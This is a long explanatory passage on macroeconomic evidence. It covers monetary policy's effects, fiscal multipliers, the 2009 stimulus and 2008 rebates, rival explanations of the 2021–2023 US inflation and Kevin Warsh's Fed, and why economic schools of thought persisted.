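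Nakamura and Steinsson find the evidence that monetary policy affects relative prices much stronger than the direct evidence that it affects output. Mussa studied the collapse in early 1973 of the Bretton Woods system, which had fixed exchange rates among the major currencies. If prices were fully flexible, a purely monetary change would not affect the real exchange rate, which compares the cost of goods in two countries in a common currency. But monthly changes in the real exchange rate between the United States and Germany became more than four times as variable after the collapse, and it is hard to think of anything else that changed so abruptly at the time.

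Nakamura and Steinsson applied a similar idea to the 30 minutes around the Fed's announcements, when almost nothing else moves interest rates. They found that an unexpected policy change moves real and nominal rates about equally, even several years ahead, and barely changes expected inflation. All the schools agree that real interest rates affect spending and output, but disagree about whether the Fed can control real rates. By showing that it can, Nakamura and Steinsson settled the disputed step without measuring output.

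Studies that take this indirect route and rely on surprises probably understate the effects of the Fed's regular behavior. After a surprise increase in rates, professional forecasters raise their predictions of growth, perhaps because they think the Fed knows something good about the economy, and a predictable policy would not have this effect.

Economists still disagree widely about the size of monetary policy's effect on output. The usual method, also used in the 2005 New Keynesian study, treats unpredicted movements in the federal funds rate as policy shocks. On September 17, 2001, the Fed cut its rate by half a point because of the terrorist attacks six days earlier. A standard model of this type counts the cut as a shock of 0.48 points because its data had not yet changed, and would wrongly attribute any weakness that followed to the cut. In 2004 the Romers proposed removing the part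 of each rate change that the Fed's own forecasts explain, to account for what the Fed knew.

Nakamura and Steinsson compared the two kinds of shock using three methods of tracing their effects, all on data for 1970 to 1996. They divided the total fall in industrial production over three years by the total rise in the real interest rate, and the ratios ranged from 0.7 to 3.5. In every case production fell when the real rate rose, as in the Volcker episode, but a central bank choosing between a quarter-point and a full-point increase also needs to know the size of the effect.

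The share of ordinary recessions that monetary policy causes is also uncertain. In 1989 the Romers found that their dates alone accounted for about a fifth of the variation in unemployment, which they took as a strong hint that demand causes most fluctuations. In *Shocks* (1994), Cochrane did not think that money accounted for most of them.

### The stimulus of 2009

In January 2009 Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, who were about to join the Obama administration, forecast unemployment with and without a large stimulus. Congress passed a $787 billion package of spending and tax cuts the next month.

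| Unemployment rate (percent) | Forecast without stimulus | Forecast with stimulus | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | about 9 | about 8 | 10.0 |
| Last quarter of 2010 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 9.5 |

Unemployment was higher with the stimulus than the forecasters had predicted it would be without one. Critics took this as proof that the policy had failed. Supporters said the economy had been in worse shape than anyone knew, and they had good evidence. At the end of January, official statisticians estimated that output had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008, a figure later revised to more than 8 percent. Unemployment had also passed 8 percent by February, before the government had spent any of the money.

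So the forecast of the economy without stimulus was wrong, but the stimulus may not have had the predicted effect either. The unemployment forecasts for late 2010 with and without stimulus differ by 1.8 points. If the stimulus lowered unemployment by that much, the rate would have been 11.3 percent without it. If it did nothing, the rate would have been 9.5 percent. Both numbers are possible, because nobody could observe the economy without stimulus.

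Romer and Bernstein had assumed that a dollar of government purchases would eventually add about $1.60 to output. John Cogan, John Taylor and two colleagues used the Smets–Wouters model instead and predicted a much smaller effect. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated how many jobs the stimulus had created, but it relied mainly on multipliers taken from earlier research, so its estimates could not serve as a test of those multipliers.

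### Measured multipliers

Wars give economists evidence about fiscal policy because governments don't start them to cure recessions. Robert Barro and Charles Redlick estimated from American defense spending that the multiplier is between 0.6 and 0.7. Almost all of their evidence comes from the two world wars and, to a lesser extent, Korea. The data from after the Korean War can't, on their own, rule out any remotely plausible value. Wars also affect output in other ways. Patriotism may lead people to work more, which would make the multiplier look too large, and rationing holds down private spending, which makes it look too small. Barro and Redlick think patriotism mattered more, while Robert Hall thinks rationing did.

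Olivier Blanchard and Roberto Perotti used ordinary peacetime budgets, and counted as a shock any change in government spending that they could not predict from recent spending, taxes and output. They found that output eventually rose by 1.29 times the initial increase in spending, though with a very wide margin of error. Valerie Ramey objected that people often hear about military spending well before it happens, so some of the effect comes before the shock appears in Blanchard and Perotti's data.

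Nakamura and Steinsson put the more credible national estimates of the government spending multiplier between 0.5 and 1, a range that fits both New Keynesian and real-business-cycle models. In a New Keynesian model, the multiplier is small if the central bank raises interest rates to offset the spending, but can be large if it does not. In a real-business-cycle model, it is small in either case. The models differ most in a deep slump with interest rates near zero, which is when governments usually debate stimulus, but few such slumps have occurred.

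Nakamura and Steinsson (2014) used national military buildups, such as the one after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, to estimate how government spending affects regional output. A buildup raises military spending much more in California than in Illinois, because California has more weapons plants. They found that for each extra dollar California received relative to Illinois, its output rose by about $1.50 relative to Illinois. Other researchers have used Italian crackdowns on Mafia-controlled towns and corrections to population counts that changed how much federal money places received. Most of their estimates are between $1.50 and $2 of relative output per dollar.

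These figures are consistent with the smaller national ones. Suppose a country consists only of California and Illinois, the government spends $10 billion in California and $2 billion in Illinois, and each dollar adds $1.50 to local output.

| Change in output ($ billion) | California | Illinois | Difference | National total | National multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed does not react | 15 | 3 | 12 | 18 | 1.5 |
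| Fed raises rates, costing each state 6 | 9 | −3 | 12 | 6 | 0.5 |

The difference between the states is the same in both rows because the Fed's reaction drops out of it, as higher federal taxes would.

The regional figure is still useful for choosing between models. Nakamura and Steinsson simulated their experiment in several of them and found that the textbook versions of both the real-business-cycle model and the New Keynesian model imply a regional multiplier below 1. The evidence therefore counts against the simplest model of each school and favors models in which output responds more strongly to demand. In those models, a national stimulus can be powerful when the central bank holds interest rates down. This supports the Keynesian side, but only for economists who accept the model's assumptions about everything the regional data don't measure.

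Regional data also provide some evidence on the 2009 stimulus. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared states that received different amounts of federal aid for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, because their Medicaid spending before the recession differed. They found that $100,000 of aid kept about four more people in work for a year. This makes it hard to argue that the aid did nothing for the states that received it, but it does not show how many jobs the aid added nationwide.

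### Tax rebates

Economists tested models of household spending using the tax rebates that the US government sent out in 2001 and 2008. The last digits of a taxpayer's Social Security number determined when the money arrived, so the timing was effectively random. David Johnson, Jonathan Parker and Nicholas Souleles studied the 2001 payments, and Parker, Souleles and two colleagues studied those of 2008. By their estimates, households spent roughly 25 percent of the money on nondurable goods, such as food, within three months. For the 2008 payments, including durable goods such as cars raises the estimate to between 50 and 90 percent.

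Jacob Orchard, Valerie Ramey and Johannes Wieland later asked whether estimates this large made sense for the whole economy. The 2008 rebates came to about $100 billion, mostly paid between late April and July. If households had spent 70 percent of that within three months, they would have added $70 billion, close to 3 percent of a quarter's consumer spending. Total consumer spending barely changed that spring, so without the rebates it would have had to fall by almost 3 percent and recover at about the time Lehman Brothers failed in September. Orchard, Ramey and Wieland built such paths with a New Keynesian model and judged them implausible, because neither forecasters nor commentators at the time saw a collapse coming in the spring.

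They offer two explanations. First, the statistical method partly used households that had already received their rebate as a comparison group for later ones. The early households' spending was by then falling back to normal, which made the later households' spending look larger than it was. Second, when many households try to buy cars at once, car prices rise and other people put off buying, so total spending rises by less than the recipients' spending does.

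This is a strong challenge to the larger estimates, though it depends on a judgment about a path for consumption that nobody observed. The corrected estimates are still well above zero, so they don't support the theory that households ignore one-off payments. Because the checks were sent at random times, economists could measure how recipients responded, but they still needed a model to estimate the effect on everyone else.

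### Which results carry over

These studies make it hard to maintain that monetary policy never affects output or that households save almost all of a windfall. Either side can explain the rebate evidence by adding limits on borrowing to its models, so that evidence doesn't refute a whole school. The evidence that the Fed can move real interest rates weakens real-business-cycle theory more, because it contradicts a claim that the school's policy advice depended on.

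Economists are less sure how far these results apply elsewhere. The effect of a policy depends on how the central bank responds, how the government pays for it and how much spare capacity the economy has. Nakamura and Steinsson point out that it also depends on how long people expect the policy to last and whether it surprises them. A multiplier measured during a war with rationing may therefore be a poor guide to the multiplier in a recession with interest rates at zero.

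The Romers publicly tested their estimates in this way. They concluded that the Fed had made another contractionary decision in July 2022, and in January 2023 they wrote that the effects on unemployment were probably still to come. By their average estimate, the tightening should have added 1.6 percentage points to the unemployment rate by October 2024. The rate rose from 3.5 to 4.1 percent, and output grew by nearly 3 percent in both 2023 and 2024.

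Their estimate was relative to what unemployment would have been without the tightening, so a smaller rise does not by itself refute it. But if the tightening added 1.6 points, unemployment would otherwise have been 2.5 percent, a rate the United States last had in 1953. It seems more likely that the effect was smaller than in earlier episodes, or that something else was lowering unemployment at the same time.

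## Four explanations of the inflation of 2021–2023

The tightening of July 2022, which the Romers added to their list, was part of the Fed's response to the highest American inflation in forty years. Economists have explained that inflation in at least four ways: too much money, too much spending, too little supply, and government debt that people did not expect to be repaid. Some of these economists had published forecasts before prices began rising rapidly.

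### The official figures

M2 consists of cash, checking and savings deposits, small time deposits and retail money-market funds. According to the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures*, M2 in the thirteen weeks ending February 1, 2021 was 24.9 percent higher than a year earlier. Its fastest growth in the 1970s was about 14 percent. Between March 2020 and March 2021 Congress also passed about $5 trillion of pandemic support, close to a quarter of a year's output. The last large part of this support was the $1.9 trillion American Rescue Plan.

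Supply was disrupted at the same time. A shortage of computer chips held back car production, and used-car prices rose 45 percent in the year to June 2021. Ships queued outside California's ports. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 then pushed up the prices of oil, gas and grain, and by June US consumer energy prices were about 42 percent higher than a year earlier.

| Month | M2, change from a year earlier (percent) | Consumer prices, change from a year earlier (percent) | Unemployment (percent) | Top of the Fed's target range (percent) |
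|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 7 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| February 2021 | 27 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 0.25 |
| December 2021 | 12 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 0.25 |
| June 2022 | 6 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 1.75 |
| June 2023 | −4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 5.25 |

Inflation fell by two thirds in 2023, and unemployment did not rise. That fall has proved as hard to explain as the earlier rise in inflation.

### Too much money

The British monetarist Tim Congdon warned in the *Wall Street Journal* in April 2020 that growth in the money supply would bring inflation back. This was a bold forecast, because consumer prices were barely rising. Steve Hanke and John Greenwood wrote in the same newspaper in July 2021 that inflation would be at least 6 percent by the end of the year and might reach 9 percent. It ended the year at 7.0 percent, but it had already passed 5 percent when they wrote.

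The quantity theory fits the four years as a whole quite well. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, M2 grew by a little over a third and total spending by nearly 30 percent, so velocity ended only about 5 percent lower. Velocity had fallen by a fifth while people were shut in and saving, then mostly recovered. Congdon and Greenwood had expected people to spend the money they had built up.

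Economists can turn this reasoning into a forecast with a measure called P-star, the price level that the current stock of money would support if velocity and output were at their trends:

P* = M × trend velocity / trend output

If money grows 25 percent, trend output grows 2 percent and trend velocity stays the same, P* rises by about 22.5 percent, and prices would have to rise a lot to reach it. *A Return to Monetarism?* (2026), from the investment firm Hudson Bay Capital, applies the method to recent data and concludes that policy was extremely loose just after the pandemic and that the Fed should have tightened sooner. But the calculation was made after the fact, and it depends on choosing the right trend for velocity.

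The monetary account does worst at explaining the year after the peak. M2 fell from a year earlier for the first time since the series began in 1959, and in August 2022 Hanke predicted a "whopper" of a recession in 2023. Output instead grew by nearly 3 percent that year. Monetarists can answer that people were still spending the money they had accumulated in 2020 and 2021. That is probably true, but Hanke knew about those balances when he made the forecast.

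### Too much spending

In February 2021 Lawrence Summers, who had attacked Prescott's theory in the 1980s, compared the proposed Rescue Plan with the shortfall in output. Official projections put the shortfall at about $50 billion a month, shrinking to $20 billion by the end of the year. The plan would add about $150 billion a month, at least three times the shortfall. The 2009 stimulus had been about half the size of the shortfall at the time. Summers warned of inflationary pressure of a kind not seen in a generation, and Blanchard agreed that the plan could overheat the economy badly.

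This was a Keynesian argument against a Keynesian policy, and it was right about the direction of inflation. But Summers hedged it in March, giving roughly equal odds to high inflation, a near-recession brought on by the Fed, and fast growth without inflation.

The account explains the end of the inflation less well. Summers said in June 2022 that containing inflation would take five years of unemployment above 5 percent, or one year at 10 percent. The next month he, Blanchard and Alex Domash published a paper arguing that job vacancies had never fallen much without a substantial rise in unemployment. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, and the Fed economist Andrew Figura argued that vacancies could fall without one this time because they were so unusually high. The data could distinguish between these views and supported Waller and Figura. Vacancies fell from about 12 million in March 2022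 to about 9 million at the end of 2023, when unemployment was still below 4 percent.

In 2023 Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson proposed a revised Phillips curve that is flat in normal times and steep once vacancies outnumber the unemployed. When it is steep, extra demand raises inflation a lot, and removing that demand lowers inflation quickly with few job losses. This explains both the rise and the fall in inflation, but economists have few other cases to check it against, because vacancies have rarely outnumbered the unemployed since the Second World War.

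### Too little supply

Fed officials thought the shortages were temporary. In March 2021 their median projection for inflation was 2.4 percent that year and 2.0 percent the next, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Fed uses for its inflation target. Actual inflation was above 5 percent in both years. Paul Krugman, a Keynesian who had also expected the inflation to pass quickly, admitted in 2022 that he had been wrong.

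Bernanke and Blanchard gave the supply account its most careful form in a 2023 study. Their model has equations for wages, prices, and short-run and long-run expectations of inflation. Wages depend on vacancies per unemployed worker, expected inflation, and workers' efforts to catch up with past price rises. Prices depend on wages, energy and food prices, and shortages, which Bernanke and Blanchard measured partly by Google searches for the word "shortage." They estimated what each influence contributed by running the model without it.

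Bernanke and Blanchard found that shocks to prices, mainly from energy, food and shortages, caused most of the early surge. The tight labor market contributed little at first, but its contribution was growing and was likely to last longer. Blanchard had been right to expect inflation, but he later attributed most of it to causes other than the overheated labor market he had feared. Evidence from Europe also supports the supply account. Broad money in the euro area grew less than half as fast as in the United States, yet inflation there peaked higher, at 10.6 percent, after Russia cut its gas deliveries.

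This account doesn't easily explain why Americans were buying so much. When supply shrinks, people should end up with fewer goods, but in the spring of 2021 they were buying about 15 percent more goods than before the pandemic, and the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach handled record numbers of containers that year. Excess demand therefore caused some of the shortages. Bernanke and Blanchard's method can't separate these from shortages caused by reduced supply, because it takes the shortages as given.

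Monetarists also object on principle. Hanke and Greenwood (2026), in *Kevin Warsh just revealed a huge change for the Fed*, argue that changes in relative prices cannot produce a lasting rise in the overall price level unless money has already grown too fast. By this reasoning, people who pay more for gasoline have less to spend at restaurants, so restaurant prices fall. Krugman (2025), in *Money Isn't Everything*, calls the idea that inflation is entirely a matter of the money supply "vulgar monetarism" and points to the ships that could not unload. The disagreement is about whether prices are sticky. If restaurants don't lower their prices when demand falls, more expensive gasoline raises the average price, and restaurants cut jobs instead.

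### Too much unbacked debt

The fourth explanation is the fiscal theory of the price level, which Eric Leeper, Christopher Sims and Michael Woodford developed in the 1990s and John Cochrane has since championed. It treats government debt somewhat like shares in a company:

government debt in dollars / price level = present value of expected budget surpluses

The surpluses are tax receipts minus non-interest spending, adjusted for inflation. If the government issues more debt and people expect higher taxes or lower spending to repay it, both sides of the equation rise and prices need not change. If they expect neither, they feel richer and try to spend their bonds and money, and prices rise until the debt is worth only what the expected surpluses can support.

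Before the pandemic, investors and the Fed held about $17 trillion of federal debt. In the fiscal theory, adding $5 trillion that nobody expected to be repaid would raise the price level by 5/17, or about 29 percent. Consumer prices rose about 19 percent between February 2020 and December 2023, roughly 10 points more than 2 percent inflation would have produced. A fiscal theorist would therefore infer that people expected about two thirds of the new debt to be repaid. Nobody measured that expectation, so the share is whatever makes the equation hold, like a markup shock in a New Keynesian model.

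The fiscal theory explains the timing of the fall rather well. Inflation began to come down in July 2022, when the Fed's rate was still about seven percentage points below it. In the standard New Keynesian account, the central bank has to raise its rate above inflation to bring inflation down. In the fiscal theory, a single batch of unbacked debt causes a single rise in the price level, after which inflation fades even if the central bank is slow to raise rates. Supply theorists can also explain the timing, since freight costs and oil prices were falling by then.

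Cochrane had warned in a 2011 essay, *Inflation and Debt*, that a loss of confidence in the federal budget could set off inflation that the Fed would be unable to stop, though he gave no date. Inflation stayed low for the rest of the decade as the debt grew. After the later surge, it fell in 2023 while the deficit widened from about $1.4 trillion to $1.7 trillion. The Congressional Budget Office still expects the deficit to grow, from $1.9 trillion in 2026 to $3.1 trillion in 2036, according to The Daily Economy's *Indebted to the Printing Press*. If expected surpluses set the price level, it is hard to see why inflation came down as the outlook for them got worse. Cochrane also leaves room for supply. In *monetary policy*, a list of his articles, he describes one from 2024 as drawing two lessons from the inflation, that supply limits what an economy can do and that a government can borrow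 only so much.

### The quiet years after 2008

A $1,400 relief check added to bank deposits, household spending power and federal debt at the same time, so the 2021 data alone can't show which of the three mattered for inflation. The years after the 2008 financial crisis are more useful because the three did not move together then.

Between August 2008 and August 2014, the Fed's bond purchases raised the monetary base, which is currency plus the reserves that banks hold at the Fed, from under $0.9 trillion to about $4 trillion. Allan Meltzer, a founder of the Shadow Open Market Committee, warned in 2009 that inflation was coming. Consumer prices rose about 1.4 percent a year over those six years.

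Monetarists such as Congdon and Greenwood answer that inflation depends on broad money, and that it did not surge after 2008. When the Fed buys a bond from a bank, the bank holds reserves in place of the bond and no household has more money. When it buys from a pension fund, the fund's deposit grows, but in those years banks were cutting their lending, which reduces deposits. In 2020 and 2021 the government sent out money directly while the Fed and the banks bought much of its debt, so deposits grew dollar for dollar.

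The distinction is sound, and M2 growth of nearly 7 percent a year after 2008 was ordinary. But total spending grew only about half as fast, so M2 velocity fell by about a fifth in those six years. Unlike after 2020, it did not recover. A forecaster who relied on M2 and assumed steady velocity would still have predicted too much inflation, though much less than Meltzer feared.

The fiscal theory has trouble explaining the same years, because federal deficits from 2009 to 2012 also came to about $5 trillion. Fiscal theorists reply that politicians were then promising to repay, and that falling real interest rates made each future surplus worth more. Their explanation for the Fed's purchases is simpler, since the purchases exchanged one kind of government debt for another and left the total unchanged. The spending account fits the period best, because output was far below normal and the extra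 demand could employ idle workers.

### Money returns to the Fed

The inflation has also changed what the Fed says about money, through the appointment of a new chairman. Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor nominated by President Trump, took office on May 22, 2026. *Trump's $1.2 trillion Helicopter-Drop* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) cites a Reuters column on Warsh's view that the slow response to M2 growth after the pandemic was the biggest macroeconomic policy mistake in 45 years.

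In its July report to Congress, the Federal Reserve (2026) included a paragraph on money, which it began by conceding that the stock of money is difficult to measure. Money Moves Markets' *A cynical view of central bank money-speak* reports that Warsh told questioners he is not a monetarist but has the "old-fashioned view that monetary policy has something to do with money," and suggests that the Fed's attention to money may be tokenism.

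Warsh (2026), in *In Our Time*, his August speech at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, listed seven principles. The fifth makes short-term interest rates the Fed's main tool, and the sixth is "money matters." He granted that the sixth is unfashionable but said that "money has something important to do with monetary policy," whether the central bank or the banking system creates it. He also granted that financial innovation alters the links between the monetary base, velocity and the economy, but said this is no reason to ignore "the ultimate effects of money on financial conditions and prices." He did not name a measure of money or say how much growth in it would change a decision, and a cross-check needs both.

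Hanke and Greenwood, who describe themselves as almost the last monetarists in the world, conclude that Warsh is "at least a follower of the camp." Part of their evidence is that he distinguishes overall inflation from changes in individual prices and looks at trends more than single data points, but a New Keynesian could do both. They also define monetarism as the view that a central bank does best by targeting money growth, and Warsh is not a monetarist by that definition.

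The monetary data also gave Warsh little reason to tighten. FRED's *M2* (2026) shows growth of 5.5 percent in the year to June. Hudson Bay Capital, though sympathetic to monetary analysis, found that most measures of money implied policy was close to neutral and did not account for the latest inflation. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2026) links the rise in inflation in 2025 to tariffs and the further jump from March 2026 to energy prices after the Middle East conflict began. At Jackson Hole, Warsh based his argument on inflation itself, which was 3.7 percent on the PCE index. The Fed raised its rate in September.

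Critics think the sixth principle is a mistake. In *A BACKWARD, LESS FOGGY FED*, Constâncio (2026), a former vice president of the European Central Bank, finds it puzzling that Warsh admits the links are unstable and still relies on money's ultimate effects. He says money demand became "hopelessly unstable" and researchers gave up on monetary aggregates long ago. Before the speech, Bill Dudley (2026), a former president of the New York Fed, had argued in *Warsh has deeper problems than a rocky start at the Fed* that the Fed now sets an interest rate and supplies banks with ample reserves, so broad money mostly follows the demand for credit. Ando and Modigliani made a similar point against Friedman and Meiselman in 1965. This argument applies less well to 2020 and 2021, when deposits grew mainly because the government was sending out money.

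In OMFIF's *Jackson Hole 2026* (2026), the former Treasury official Mark Sobel worries more about the government's finances. He sees signs of fiscal dominance, in which a government's borrowing costs begin to dictate central bank policy, and notes that the president has called for cutting interest rates by three percentage points to save the government interest. A fiscal theorist would share this worry for a different reason.

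Warsh has also set up five task forces to review the Fed's work. *Les cinq travaux de Warsh* (2026), from the French economic research institute OFCE, interprets the one on inflation as a sign that he thinks the causes of American inflation are poorly understood. The Federal Reserve's *Inflation Frameworks* (2026) lists the inflation task force's three leaders: Gregory Mankiw, who helped found New Keynesian economics; Thomas Sargent, who helped found the new classical school; and William White, a former adviser at the Bank for International Settlements. Warsh said in August that the task forces' recommendations would not affect current decisions.

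## Why the schools survived: competing explanations

Economists have offered several explanations for why schools such as Mankiw's and Sargent's have lasted for decades. The kindest is that the evidence was too weak to change opinions faster, and the harshest is that economists ignored good evidence out of loyalty to their leaders.

### Scarce evidence

Suppose the data from a typical recession are twice as likely if theory A is true as if theory B is true. An economist who starts out believing B is ten times as likely as A will need four recessions before she favors A, and seven before she thinks A is ten times as likely as B. The United States has had a recession about every six and a half years since 1947, so she will change her mind after about 26 years and become confident after about 46. A colleague who began with even odds will be confident after about 26. They will disagree for most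 of their careers, although neither is ignoring any evidence.

Chatelain and Ralf give reasons to think even this is optimistic. Comparisons between similar countries, such as North and South Korea or East and West Germany, provide only two observations each. Correlations among the main economic series rarely hold for longer than 10 to 20 years, because technology, regulation and exchange rate systems change. By the time researchers have collected more data, the economy may therefore have changed too much for the old and new data to be combined.

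Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, found that economists' opinions do follow research where it exists. They studied a panel that the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business draws equally from seven top economics departments. Each week the panel members say whether they agree with a statement about economics. Across 80 statements, a quarter of the answers were "uncertain." When a question had a large academic literature, the share of uncertain answers was 25 percentage points lower than when it had none, and the share that contradicted the majority was 8 points lower. Gordon and Dahl judged for themselves which literatures were large, but a few doubtful classifications could not explain differences this big.

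The main objection is that real-business-cycle theorists took about fifteen years after the Volcker recessions to accept sticky prices. Chatelain and Ralf add that unstable estimates of velocity did not stop the monetarists of the 1970s and 1980s, and that modelers set aside the long history of housing bubbles and financial crises until 2008. How serious the objection is depends on how much evidence a single episode provides. Fifteen years is not a long delay if the Volcker recessions were only twice as likely under one theory as under its rival, but if they were twenty times as likely, they should have persuaded all but the most committed economists.

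### Tests that changed no minds

The schools may have survived because economists, despite having plenty of evidence, spent their effort on a kind that persuades nobody. In *The Scientific Illusion in Empirical Macroeconomics*, Summers (1991) challenged readers to name one meaningful hypothesis about economic behavior that had fallen into disrepute because of a formal statistical test. He noted that natural scientists rush to check their rivals' claims, while economists rarely repeat one another's estimates. He took this as a sign that the estimates seldom affect anyone's opinion.

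His main example was the work of Lars Hansen and Kenneth Singleton, who in 1982 and 1983 tested a theory that connects consumption with the returns on assets. In the theory, a typical household saves until its last dollar is worth as much to it invested as spent. For every asset, this means that

average of [β × (consumption growth)^(−γ) × return] = 1

Growth and returns are written as ratios, so 2 percent growth is 1.02. β, slightly below 1, measures the household's patience, and γ measures how much it dislikes swings in consumption. If β is 0.99, γ is 2 and consumption grows steadily by 2 percent a year, the return must be 1.02² / 0.99, or about 5 percent. The condition must also hold whatever people knew in advance, such as last period's returns, so there are more conditions than unknowns. Hansen and Singleton chose the β and γ that came closest to satisfying all the conditions in American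 data for 1959 to 1981. They then tested the theory by how far the conditions still were from holding, and it failed.

Summers thought that nobody had learned much from this. Economists already knew that the theory was literally false, since many households own no assets. They needed to know how wrong it was, and a test statistic doesn't measure that. Suppose a theory says that some average is zero when it is really 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 observations that error is half a standard error and the theory passes, but with 10,000 the same error is five standard errors and the theory is rejected.

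The rejection also left open which part of the theory was at fault. Hansen and Singleton had to decide whether to count returns before or after tax, whether children need as much consumption as adults, and whether clothing is a durable good. Any of these assumptions could have caused the rejection. Summers doubted that, even if the theory had passed, anyone would have used the estimates to predict the effect of a tax cut, because that effect depends much more on whether people can borrow and whether they notice that the cut is temporary. The paper won the Frisch medal, a prize for papers in *Econometrica*, even though economists had already found data errors that affected its conclusions.

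Summers contrasted it with Mehra and Prescott's 1985 paper on the same theory, which used no formal test. Stocks returned about six percentage points a year more than safe assets, and the theory could account for less than half a point of that gap. Readers could see how large the failure was and that treating clothing differently would not fix it. Summers had attacked Prescott's account of business cycles five years earlier, so loyalty to a school does not explain his praise for the 1985 paper.

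Summers thought that simple patterns and well-chosen historical episodes had changed economists' minds. In his account, they gave up the idea of a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment because inflation rose in the 1970s and unemployment didn't fall, which made an existing theoretical argument compelling. He also thought that Friedman and Schwartz's history did more than any econometric study to convince economists that money matters. The answers that Nakamura and Steinsson collected from prominent macroeconomists about 25 years later support his view.

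Persuasive evidence can still be misleading. Summers found Friedman and Schwartz's account of the 1937 downturn more convincing than any statistical test of whether money predicts output. Paul Romer says the same account impressed him as a student, but Christina and David Romer's work later led him to rely on the Volcker episode instead. The Romers corrected one historical argument with another, but they also checked their result against random dates, so the correction relied partly on formal methods. Mishkin's tests of whether expected money affects output are another partial answer to Summers's challenge, because few economists afterward defended the pure version of the claim that it doesn't. Summers admitted that he had drawn the line between formal and informal research too sharply.

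### Deference to leaders

Paul Romer believes that macroeconomists had the facts and that many of them chose to disregard them. He conjectures that a mathematical science can fail after a few talented researchers win respect for real advances. Admiration for them turns into deference, and other researchers begin to work along the lines they recommend. In a healthy field, the facts lead independent researchers toward the same answers. When researchers coordinate by following the leaders instead, the field can carry on without the facts, and evidence against the leaders' theory gradually stops mattering.

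Romer saw the same pattern in the physicist Lee Smolin's book on string theory, which treats the basic particles of matter as tiny vibrating strings. Smolin listed seven traits of string theorists, including great self-confidence, a loyalty to the group that resembles religious faith, little interest in outsiders' work, and a habit of interpreting evidence optimistically. String theorists say they cannot collect data at the energies their theory describes. Smolin replied that they could have worked on the many unexplained facts in physics, and Romer gives a similar reply to macroeconomists who say they lack evidence.

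Romer's evidence is mostly personal. He reports that some economists agree with him in private but will not say so in public, and that some have urged him to keep quiet too. After he criticized a paper by Robert Lucas, a friend of Lucas's told him, "you are killing Bob." Romer says he could speak out because he had left academia and no longer needed journals or honors.

Romer also describes loyalty among Lucas, Prescott and Sargent, who had faced sarcastic and sometimes wrongheaded criticism together in the 1970s. In 1994 Lucas accepted John Cochrane's view that economists knew little for certain about the real effects of monetary instability in the postwar United States. But in the 2003 address that endorsed Prescott's estimate, Lucas put the gain from more predictable monetary policy at hundredths of a percent of consumption. Romer attributes this change to friendship. Lucas gave a different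 explanation in 2013, writing that he had been speaking only of the postwar decades and that he blamed monetary causes for the slump after Lehman Brothers failed.

The other example is better evidence. In 1980 Lucas used data for 1953 to 1977 to show that the demand for money was proportional to the price level. In 2011 Sargent and Paolo Surico found that Lucas's method gave a very different result for the years after the Volcker disinflation, and that a change in how the Fed supplied money could explain the difference. They wrote that Lucas had meant to show just this kind of dependence on monetary policy. Romer calls that account of Lucas's purpose implausible and doubts that Sargent would have been so gentle with a Keynesian, though Sargent did publish the unfavorable result.

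Nobody has counted how often critics of a leader lost jobs or publications, or compared the leaders' admirers with other economists, so the evidence is limited to two examples and some private conversations. Romer's account predicts that people with secure reputations will be the ones to speak, so prominent critics are weak evidence against it, including Summers, who attacked Prescott in 1986, and Blanchard, who criticized DSGE models in the same year as Romer. Young economists are a better test because they have the most to lose. Gordon and Dahl found that two younger members of the panel were more likely to disagree with each other than two members of different ages, and they suggest that a young economist can gain by successfully challenging an accepted view. However, younger members were less willing to give an opinion, and all of them already had posts at leading departments.

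Kocherlakota (2016), a former president of the Minneapolis Fed, makes a more serious objection in *Thoughts on "The Trouble with Macroeconomics"*. He largely accepts Romer's complaints about the models but not his view that the field defers to Lucas, Sargent and Prescott. He points out that several lines of research flourished over thirty years without their support, and sometimes against their active opposition. All three also took their own work in new directions that the mainstream did not adopt, which would be surprising if the field deferred to them. Kocherlakota instead blames economists' preference for what he calls machines, which are models that many researchers can use to answer many questions, such as the three-equation New Keynesian model. Economists reward the people who build and improve such models more than those who slowly gather evidence on how people form expectations.

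Monetarism also fits poorly with Romer's explanation. It lost its place even though, as Chatelain and Ralf note, it was led by a Nobel laureate with political influence and had institutional support at the Fed and the Bundesbank.

### Politics and values

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists disagree about policies mainly because they predict different effects. If he was right, better evidence should narrow the disagreement. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested this by sending questionnaires to specialists at 40 leading American research universities. They received answers from 65 labor economists and 69 public finance economists. The questions covered policies, such as raising the minimum wage; parameters, such as how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would cost; and values, such as how much the respondent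 cared about equality compared with efficiency.

| Median correlation between | Labor economists | Public finance economists |
|---|---|---|
| Values and policy views | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Policy views and the parameters that bear on them | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Values and parameters | 0.18 | 0.15 |

A correlation of 0.53 means that one variable accounts for about 28 percent of the variation in the other, while one of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 percent. An economist's values therefore predicted her policy advice much better than her beliefs about what the policy would do. The respondents were also overconfident. Each gave a range meant to contain the true parameter with 95 percent probability, but for most questions a large proportion of these ranges did not include the group's average estimate.

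If macroeconomists are like the economists Fuchs and colleagues surveyed, a school's advice could survive almost any evidence about the economy. But the survey did not cover macroeconomists, and only 39 percent of the labor economists replied. Respondents may also have guessed hastily at the parameters, which would weaken the correlations in the second row. And their stated values may partly reflect beliefs about facts, since someone who thinks redistribution is very costly may say she cares less about equality. Fuchs and colleagues considered this last possibility but were not persuaded.

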